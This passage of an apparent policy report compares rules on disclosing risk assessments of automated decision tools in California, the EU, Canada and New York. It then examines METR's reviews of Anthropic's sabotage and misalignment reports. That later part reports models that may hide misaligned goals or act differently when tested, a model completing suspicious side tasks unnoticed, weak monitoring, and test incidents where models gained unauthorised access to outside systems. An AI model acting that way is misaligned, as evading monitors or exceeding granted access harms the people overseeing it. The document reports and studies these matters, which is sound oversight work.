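The CPPA dropped the abridged assessments when it revised the proposal in May 2025, and its board adopted the revised rules that July. The agency explains that businesses had asked to spend less time and money on submissions, and that the remaining information is enough to check whether they are carrying out assessments and to write the public report. The revision also extended the deadline for handing over a full report from 10 business days to 30 calendar days, which matches Colorado's privacy rules. Under the earlier text, a designated executive would have certified that they had reviewed, understood and approved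 all of the company's assessments. The executive now attests only that the information in the filing is correct and that the company "has conducted a risk assessment" for the relevant activities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Preparing for CCPA's Proposed Article 10 Risk Assessments and Certification Mandates*.

The cuts to the full report are probably more important, because they limit what officials can learn even when they ask. The 2024 draft required a business to state whether it had evaluated a decision-making tool to ensure it worked as intended and did not discriminate. The final rules mention policies to ensure this only as a safeguard that a business may consider. They also no longer require a business to identify how its safeguards address the harms. The agency confirms that it stopped requiring businesses to document the benefits and negative impacts to "simplify implementation for businesses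 at this time".

An employer could therefore comply fully with a request by sending a report that doesn't show whether anyone had checked the software's accuracy for women or older applicants. Some reports will contain more than the minimum because California lets a business reuse an assessment it wrote for another state. Colorado, for example, requires businesses to document how they weighed risks against benefits, as Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) points out. Privacy World also thinks the cuts make the rules less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge.

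The assessment has also become somewhat weaker. Under the 2024 draft, a business could not start an activity if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. The corresponding section of the final rules only restates the statute's goal for risk assessments. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules* reports that John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the board that the rules had been "hollowed out in troubling ways". In effect, the agency replies that it has balanced simplicity against accountability by making a senior executive answer for the filing under penalty of perjury. But that penalty is a strong deterrent only against false statements, and the rules now require few statements from the executive.

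The terms may change again before the first deadline. In November 2026, the board considered amending several provisions, including Section 7157, which governs the filings, according to CPPA's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026). Most of the package concerns signals that let people opt out of the sale of their data. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, opened a formal comment period on the opt-out rules on 4 December (CalPrivacy, 2026).

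### Which decisions California covers

The agency also narrowed the range of tools covered. Its earlier definition of automated decision-making technology included software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The final definition covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces the human decision, meaning that the business acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

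EPIC (2025) objected that people tend to over-rely on automated systems, so software that only assists a decision may in practice determine it. The three-part test partly addresses this objection. A recruiter who approves every recommendation unread would fail, but one who reads each file and still defers to the score could pass. The employer also decides whether its own recruiters pass the test, and if it concludes that they do, it may not have to produce an assessment that anyone could request.

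Businesses must assess some of these tools on other grounds. The rules also cover certain software that draws inferences about job applicants or employees by systematically observing them, and most uses of sensitive personal information. But the agency removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from its list of significant decisions. The privacy law generally does not apply to non-profits or government agencies, so a welfare office that uses software to screen claims has no duty under these rules.

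*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' requirements, which both start on 1 January 2027. Colorado's new law is broader in both the tools and the decisions it covers. It applies to tools that "make, guide or assist" a decision if they influence the outcome more than trivially, and it includes insurance, essential government services and public benefits.

California and Colorado also require some disclosure to the people affected. Before using the software, a California business must explain how it works and which categories of information affect its output. Afterwards, a person can ask for the output about them and how the business used it. Colorado entitles anyone who receives an adverse decision to a plain-language explanation of the software's role in it. Rejected applicants can therefore learn about their own cases, which the agency's tally does not show. However,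 an applicant cannot tell from their own output whether the tool rejects one group more often than another, and California businesses may withhold trade secrets from these explanations.

### European assessments that stay with their authors

Since 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. This expressly includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly significant decisions, so it covers most automated credit scoring and much automated hiring. The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out its safeguards. Unlike this assessment, California's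 report does not have to include the risks.

The GDPR does not generally require organisations to publish the result of an assessment or to file it. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities confirmed that publication is not legally required, but encouraged organisations to consider releasing at least a summary or the conclusion. An authority can order an organisation to hand over its assessment during an investigation, but it does not regularly receive a list of existing assessments.

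The organisation must approach the authority on its own initiative only when its assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards. Article 36 then requires it to consult the authority and provide the assessment before it starts the processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six weeks, and it can use its other powers to prohibit the processing.

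An organisation's own conclusion therefore determines whether anyone outside sees its analysis. A bank must show the authority its reasoning if it concludes that its credit model still poses a high risk, but can keep the file to itself if it concludes that its safeguards are adequate, even when the reasoning behind that conclusion is weaker. This saves regulators from reading thousands of routine documents, but it also means they see the assessments of organisations that admit to a problem and not those of organisations that overlooked one.

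Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment for public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI system, and for any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. If a data protection assessment already covers part of this, the new assessment only has to complement it.

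The organisation must notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act for such systems, of the results by submitting a completed template. The AI Office is responsible for the template, and how much analysis the authority receives will depend largely on the questions in it. Asking organisations for the risks and the evidence behind them would be far more useful than asking whether they have considered the risks.

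A public authority must also register its use of the system in an EU database and include a summary of the findings of its fundamental rights assessment and of any data protection assessment. The public can read these entries, except those on law enforcement, migration and border control, which go into a restricted section and do not need to include the summaries.

Disclosure depends heavily on who uses the software. A city that uses AI to decide on welfare claims will notify the authority and publish a summary. A bank that scores borrowers will notify the authority but publish nothing. The EU AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but a private employer that uses it to screen applicants generally does not have to carry out the Article 27 assessment. The only assessment is then the GDPR one, which the employer keeps in its own files.

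The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 27 covers. Until then, Europeans have no general right to read even a summary of how a public body assessed such a system.

### Canada's published questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to publish assessments of their automated decision systems. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make, or help officials make, administrative decisions. Before launching one, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire of roughly a hundred questions, and posts the results on a government website.

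Some questions measure risk, such as whether the people affected are especially vulnerable and whether the effects of a decision can be reversed. The answers add up to a raw impact score. Other questions award points for safeguards, such as consulting experts or letting people challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool takes 15% off the raw impact score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum score, places the system at Level I (up to 25%), Level II (up to 50%), Level III (up to 75%) or Level IV (above 75%).

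Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 58%. If it earns 80% of the safeguard points, its score falls to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, which is Level II. If it earns 79%, its score stays at 58%, which is Level III. At Level II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at Level III a human must make the final decision. The department answers the safeguard questions itself, and a single answer can determine which of these rules applies.

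Canada's immigration department has published its assessment of software that sorts visitor-visa applications from abroad. The software identifies routine applications and approves them as eligible, but an officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible to Canada. Officers decide the remaining applications, and the software cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. The assessment placed the software at Level II. Readers can see the department's answers and the points each one carried, and judge whether the total is fair.

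The absence of automated refusals may be a limited safeguard, because a system that only approves people can still disadvantage others by leaving them in a slower queue. If it learned from officers' past decisions, it may also repeat their biases about who counts as routine. Readers would need approval rates by nationality or the results of a bias test to find out. The questionnaire asks whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias and, separately, whether it will make that information public. A department can answer yes to the first question and no to the second and still publish a complete assessment.

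Canada thus discloses in full how the answers produce the score, but discloses little of the evidence for the answers. For systems at Level II and above, the directive partly makes up for this by requiring a review by qualified experts. The department must publish the review in full or in a plain-language summary.

It is harder to establish how many departments comply. The Tracking Automated Government register, which Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues released in 2024, listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published fewer than two dozen assessments by then. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals, and the directive does not cover some older systems, so the gap does not measure violations. Departments also do not have to publish their reasons when they decide a tool is outside the directive, or even that they have decided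 it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing assessment was required.

### New York City's impact ratios

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

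The main figure in the summary is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law requires this calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The following invented figures for 800 applicants show why the combination matters.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
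|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.88 |
| White applicants | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 300 | 105 | 35% | 0.88 |
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 25 | 25% | 0.63 |

US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool meets that threshold when applicants are grouped by sex alone or race alone, but Black women get through at well under two-thirds of the rate of everyone else, which only the last four rows show. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the table and keep using the tool.

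For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, two groups could score above the median at the same rate and get interviews at very different rates. The summary need not cover age or disability, or show that the tool predicts job performance. Some of the data may come from other employers that use the same tool, whose applicants may differ.

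Still, the ratios are concrete and comparable, and neither California's filing nor Canada's questionnaire provides any figures on how a tool treats different groups. But few employers publish them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

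The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test and do not have to disclose their decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

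Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but employers with worse results have more reason to decide that the law does not apply to them or to stop using the tool. The published audits therefore can't show how hiring software in New York treats applicants in general.

Active enforcement could resolve some of this uncertainty, but a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had not enforced the law actively. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

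A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying with notice requirements. A candidate who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so failing to give any notice, the worst violation, is also the least likely to produce a complaint.

### What vendors tell public agencies

Much of the software that public bodies use comes from private vendors, so an agency's assessment of a system is limited by what the vendor shares. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, tries to solve this with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, testing and intended use. Vendors fill it in to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition keeps the completed forms in a public, searchable registry.

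In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who write or use them. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors scored highest on explaining their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning the top score. On training data, 22 received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

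Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave numbers with too little explanation to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset, so agencies could not compare two products on the same basis.

The interviews help explain why. Vendors and agencies wanted the FactSheet to serve three purposes. Vendors wanted to promote their products, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Agencies wanted evidence that a system was good enough and safe enough to buy, and most vendors supported this aim in principle. Both sides also used the form to start a working relationship in which they could later talk more frankly.

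These purposes call for different documents. A sales brochure leaves out the failures that a buyer most needs to know about. Asked about performance, one vendor cited a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which is a good reason to buy a product but doesn't measure errors in the reports. Gaps are more acceptable in a first conversation. An official recalled that a vendor gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to treat the question as a "gotcha". That trust is harder to maintain when competitors and journalists can also read the answer.

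Vendors knew about those other readers. One said that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone could get the form through a public-records request, and feared that competitors would see its answers. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Some did not have the information. Many had built their products on another company's general-purpose model and did not know what data had gone into it, so they could not have answered even on a confidential form.

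Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use a FactSheet to start a conversation and rely on independent audits, pilots or their own tests to judge quality. They also advise the coalition not to base its planned quality certification on the forms alone, because its current reviews mainly check whether a vendor has answered every question.

The study supports that advice well, but it is weaker evidence that publicity itself makes vendors less forthcoming. The questions were open-ended, no law required detailed answers, and vendors had products to sell. Any one of these could produce vague answers. The sample included some FactSheets with restricted access, but the main results combine them with the public ones. Comparing the two groups, or asking the same vendors the same questions once in public and once in confidence, would show how much vendors hold back because of who might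 read their answers.

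## What have reviewers learned from analysis that the public did not see?

A few outsiders have read more of a frontier developer's risk assessment than the public could. Much of the published evidence comes from METR, the non-profit evaluation organisation. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's assessments, each after seeing material the company kept private. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating every time but often disagreed with the reasons for it. Some of the facts that changed METR's mind were not in the reports at all, even in the redacted passages.

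### A follow-up question about the pilot report

Anthropic's pilot report rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. METR began reviewing the report in August 2025, two months before Anthropic published it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its team read the unredacted text, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. The team also read the internal evidence behind a decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

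METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability and make its test scores misleading. Another was that nobody had rewarded or penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. An outsider can't establish such facts just by testing the finished model.

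In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about this in the documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down while still having it, which would make problems harder for staff to spot when they read the reasoning.

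Anthropic corrected this problem because a reviewer asked a specific question and the company went back to its records. Access to the unredacted draft would not have revealed it, since Anthropic's first answer was mistaken.

METR also tried to check the other answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses. The company put out an open call for volunteers, but by the time of publication METR had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better training methods, had gone into the newer model.

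METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory have misaligned tendencies that never showed up in its written reasoning, and that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave accordingly. METR thought this unlikely to matter yet, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with many of the original objections before the public saw either document.

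The redactions were small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged that they struck a reasonable balance between commercial interests and transparency. The only redacted material that affected METR's own assessment concerned the difference in capability between models, so METR asked Anthropic to summarise it, and Anthropic added some detail. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Public readers could not have checked this, because they had no way to see an unmarked cut.

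### What Anthropic left out of the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report, in February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and again found that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had promised such a report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model can do.

METR agreed with the finding in March, but it had more serious objections than before. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the main evidence that the model could not do too much on its own was a small survey of Anthropic employees, so the argument still depended largely on subjective assessment. METR did not expect the survey to catch worrying new capabilities reliably. It also thought that Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model behaved better when it recognised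 a test. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recorded its position as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from such tests.

Anthropic redacted five passages of the report. It attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety, and METR had only small corrections to these explanations. METR thought that publishing the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, although the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

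Anthropic's private answers had more influence. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the report, and some of the answers changed its view of particular claims.

In one case, private information from Anthropic reassured METR enough to downgrade an issue from significant to minor. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether the model's training tasks rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that these did not look more worrying than the rest when staff did a basic check. It also shared results from further scans.

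Anthropic had argued publicly that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was so similar to Opus 4.5. METR learned privately how the two models differed in scale and training, ran its own tests, and concluded that the older model's good behaviour was not strong evidence about the newer one.

In a third case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed when instructed to do so. It then told METR, but not the public, that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than the published score. METR became slightly less worried about this skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

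METR did not assess whether each of these facts belonged in the report, so its approval of the redactions covers only five marked passages, not the information that Anthropic never included. California's redaction rule also does not cover omitted information.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed both versions. METR recommends reading its review of the original February version. That is sensible, because a reader who sees only the corrected version cannot tell how many errors got past Anthropic's own checks.

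### Agreement with a finding but not with the evidence for it

In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, from the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. The danger is that a model could take over research and development in some field and speed it up faster than people could manage. Anthropic found that the catastrophic risk from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR again saw non-public material, including some from the previous review.

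This time METR did not think the report adequately supported its finding. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

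A survey of this size can establish little, as the formula from the weapons filter example shows. Suppose the 16 respondents had been a random sample of staff and had all said that the model could not do a researcher's job. The 95% upper bound on the share of staff who thought otherwise would be 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. Excluding the missing response leaves 15 and raises the bound to about 18%. The miscount therefore barely changes the bound, but someone who sees only the totals cannot notice this kind of error. Even a perfect survey would measure what employees believe about the model, which may differ from what the model can do.

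METR's objection to the reasoning is more important than the miscount. Anthropic had asked whether a model could fully automate research. METR argued that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before fully automating it, and that this acceleration might itself be dangerous. Even if everyone surveyed correctly answered that the model could not replace them, their answers would not rule out such acceleration.

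METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the finding based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, which Anthropic had not presented. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of those fields. A regulator would have needed the full section, not just the rating, to see that a very confident conclusion was based on a small survey.

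None of the objections in METR's summary is about a redaction. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and again published separate reviews of the original and the planned changes.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers the period up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section presents the argument as eight numbered claims with supporting claims beneath them, which makes it more explicit than the argument in the February report on Opus 4.6.

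The argument starts by dividing misalignment into three kinds. Anthropic already knows about some of it. Some may be unknown but pervasive, meaning that it would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations, so that testing ought to reveal it. The rest may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. As the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, Anthropic then splits the risk from each kind into three factors, so that the total is

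risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

where p is the probability that misalignment of kind i occurs, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues that each of the three terms is small. For example, it claims that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely (a low p) and that safeguards would probably catch harm from the other two kinds (a low u).

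Thezvi objects that the equation is true by definition but of little practical use, because nobody knows how to measure its terms. That is a fair criticism of it as a calculation, but the equation is still useful for disclosure because it shows readers which factor each piece of evidence is supposed to reduce. Anthropic also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its first claim, that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", did not hold, so outsiders know which claim to examine most closely.

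Anthropic's argument supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The change reflects less confidence in the analysis as well as a worse record. A reader who saw only the rating could not tell whether the model was more dangerous or Anthropic was less certain of its assessment.

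Anthropic disclosed much that was unflattering. The report describes Model 2, which the company uses internally and does not plan to release. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which METR had asked about a year earlier, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had at one point run without monitoring. According to The Next Web, the gap in the biological-weapons filters, described earlier, lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was open when Anthropic published its February Risk Report.

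Anthropic also redacted one incident entirely, so the public can know that it happened but cannot judge how serious it was. Thezvi had been sceptical of these reports and came away with a better opinion of Anthropic, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which the public cannot check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an external review of the report but had not done so.

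A company may not know what its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic announced three cases in July after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set containing the fourth case.

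Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The mistake had come to light while the records were being prepared for an outsider, before the outsider read them.

The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February finding on that model and METR's March review both came before anyone had identified the incident. METR wrote in March that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but it shows that a clean record depends on how thoroughly someone has searched. In its first review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting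 incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

### Withheld examples and the strength of monitoring

METR's review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

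Their reasons differed, however. Anthropic's case combines limited capabilities with evidence that its models are not severely misaligned and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

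Anthropic's reasons might hold for a more capable model if the safeguards and the alignment training work, but METR's reason would not, and neither would the claim about skill in the pilot report. Anthropic already had an internal model more capable than the ones it sold. A reader who knew only that Anthropic and METR agreed would miss this difference between their reasons.

In Anthropic's equation, u is the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and reading the withheld examples raises a reviewer's estimate of it. If public readers would put u at 0.1 and a reviewer who has read the examples would put it at 0.3, the reviewer's estimate of the risk is three times as high, assuming the other factors stay the same. That estimate could still be low, so a reviewer can accept the rating while thinking considerably less of the safeguards.

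Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This limits how much anyone should learn from a reassuring result. Suppose that before reading an assessment, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods correctly return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods would also return "low" in 60% of cases where the risk is high, the regulator's estimate after seeing "low" should be

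(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6%

If the methods miss only 10% of high-risk cases, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. These numbers are invented. The published rating is the same either way, so readers need evidence of how sensitive the methods are to know how far the rating should reassure them. That evidence is part of the underlying analysis.

Anthropic could have redacted METR's review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's check. The public therefore learned from the review, though not from the redacted report, that the withheld examples counted against the monitoring. The examples themselves remained undisclosed. A reviewer can often say whether hidden evidence is favorable or unfavorable without revealing it.

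### Redactions to the reviewer's own evidence

METR had much broader access for its fifth review, published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the same subject as the May review, this time for the models of July 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

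This disagreement matters more in practice than a dispute over the quality of a survey. A company sets an early warning threshold to notice a danger before it becomes serious. If the models had crossed that threshold, the risk could still have been low in July, but Anthropic would have been wrong about how close it was to the next stage. A reader who was told only that METR agreed with the rating would also miss this.

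On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

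The pilot report's redactions had been small and mostly immaterial to METR's judgement. Here the public received METR's finding without most of its best support. Readers have a second opinion from someone with less at stake, but they cannot check the reasoning, much as when a company publishes only its own finding. The loss is greater because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so other experts might well read it differently.

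METR limited the harm from the redactions by helping readers tell which conclusions they were taking on trust. Its agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

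### Results from before and after safeguards

METR's October review also shows why readers need to know whether a model is safe because it lacks a skill or because something stops it from using that skill, a difference that test results can hide. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) that developers should report results for the model both with and without its safeguards, because either set alone can mislead.

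Three invented models illustrate the problem. The figures are the share of requests for dangerous help that each model answers usefully.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4% |
| B | 6% | 4% |
| C | 80% | 60% |

Models A and B are equally safe only while their safeguards work. If someone steals the models and removes the safeguards, or finds a way past them, A becomes very dangerous while B remains nearly harmless. A developer that reports only the results with safeguards leaves out this difference. A government needs the results without safeguards to decide how well a company must protect its models from theft.

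Reporting only the results without safeguards makes A and C look equally dangerous, even though A's safeguards stop nearly everything and C's barely work. A policymaker who saw only those results might restrict both or neither. Readers need results both with and without safeguards to tell what the safeguards contribute.

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters is a real example. Testing the public product with its filters on would not have shown how the model behaved in the contractors' unfiltered conversations. The result in the first column was closer to what applied there, although the model's training to refuse biological-weapons requests presumably still had some effect. Once Anthropic disclosed the gap, a reader with the results in both columns could have estimated how much it mattered.

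Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues also examined leading developers' published reports and found that companies rarely evaluated both versions of a model, used no standard methods, and often gave results too vague to guide policy. They recommend that the law require developers to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and that it set minimum standards for what the public receives. Their survey predates the rules described earlier. Of those rules, only the EU's Code of Practice calls for comparing the two versions.

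A pair of results is also incomplete, because both depend on how hard the testers tried. METR raised this problem about Opus 4.6 and wanted Anthropic to use stronger methods, such as additional training, before concluding that the model lacked a skill.

### One company that volunteered

All five reviews concern Anthropic, which chose to give METR access. A company that invites criticism may be more careful than its rivals, in which case their unpublished analysis could look worse. It may also write more down, and so give a reviewer more to criticise. Reviews of one company cannot show which is true. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, but it assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside those companies and did not review each company's own assessment in this way.

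METR also depends on Anthropic for much of its evidence. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied primarily on background from its own earlier work and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reviewer in this position can find contradictions and ask for more information, but it will usually miss a problem that the company has not recorded or has not thought to mention.

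A company's power to veto or edit a review can affect what the review says even if the company never uses it. To its credit, Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review and no redactions to the October one. But a reviewer who wants access next year has a reason to soften a criticism before the company sees the draft. Outsiders cannot measure this restraint because it isn't visible in the published text.

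Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify reviewers with such ties.

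The objection about authority is hard to answer, since METR could not have compelled Anthropic to hand over any documents. The objection about independence is weaker when applied to the reviews themselves. A reviewer that merely wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have written that a report failed to support its own finding, or that the company's monitoring was worse than it looked. METR's identification of specific errors is also useful whatever its motives, because Anthropic accepted several of them and changed its text.

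METR's agreement with the ratings in all five reviews deserves more suspicion. The risk may really have been low, and the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with that. But a company can greatly underestimate the risk of a rare disaster for years without one occurring. In October, METR itself doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, and it was relying on Anthropic's report. These reviews are therefore better evidence that published assessments contain gaps and errors than that their ratings are correct. They provide no evidence about a developer that has never let a reviewer read its analysis.

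## What happened in other fields when the full analysis was opened or withheld?

METR's five reviews cover one company over little more than a year. Regulators of medicines, chemical plants and banks have been deciding for much longer how much of a risk analysis to disclose and to whom, and Europe's regulators of online platforms have recently started doing the same. The best evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there have compared, trial by trial, what the public could read with what the regulator held.

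### Antidepressants in the journals and in the regulator's files

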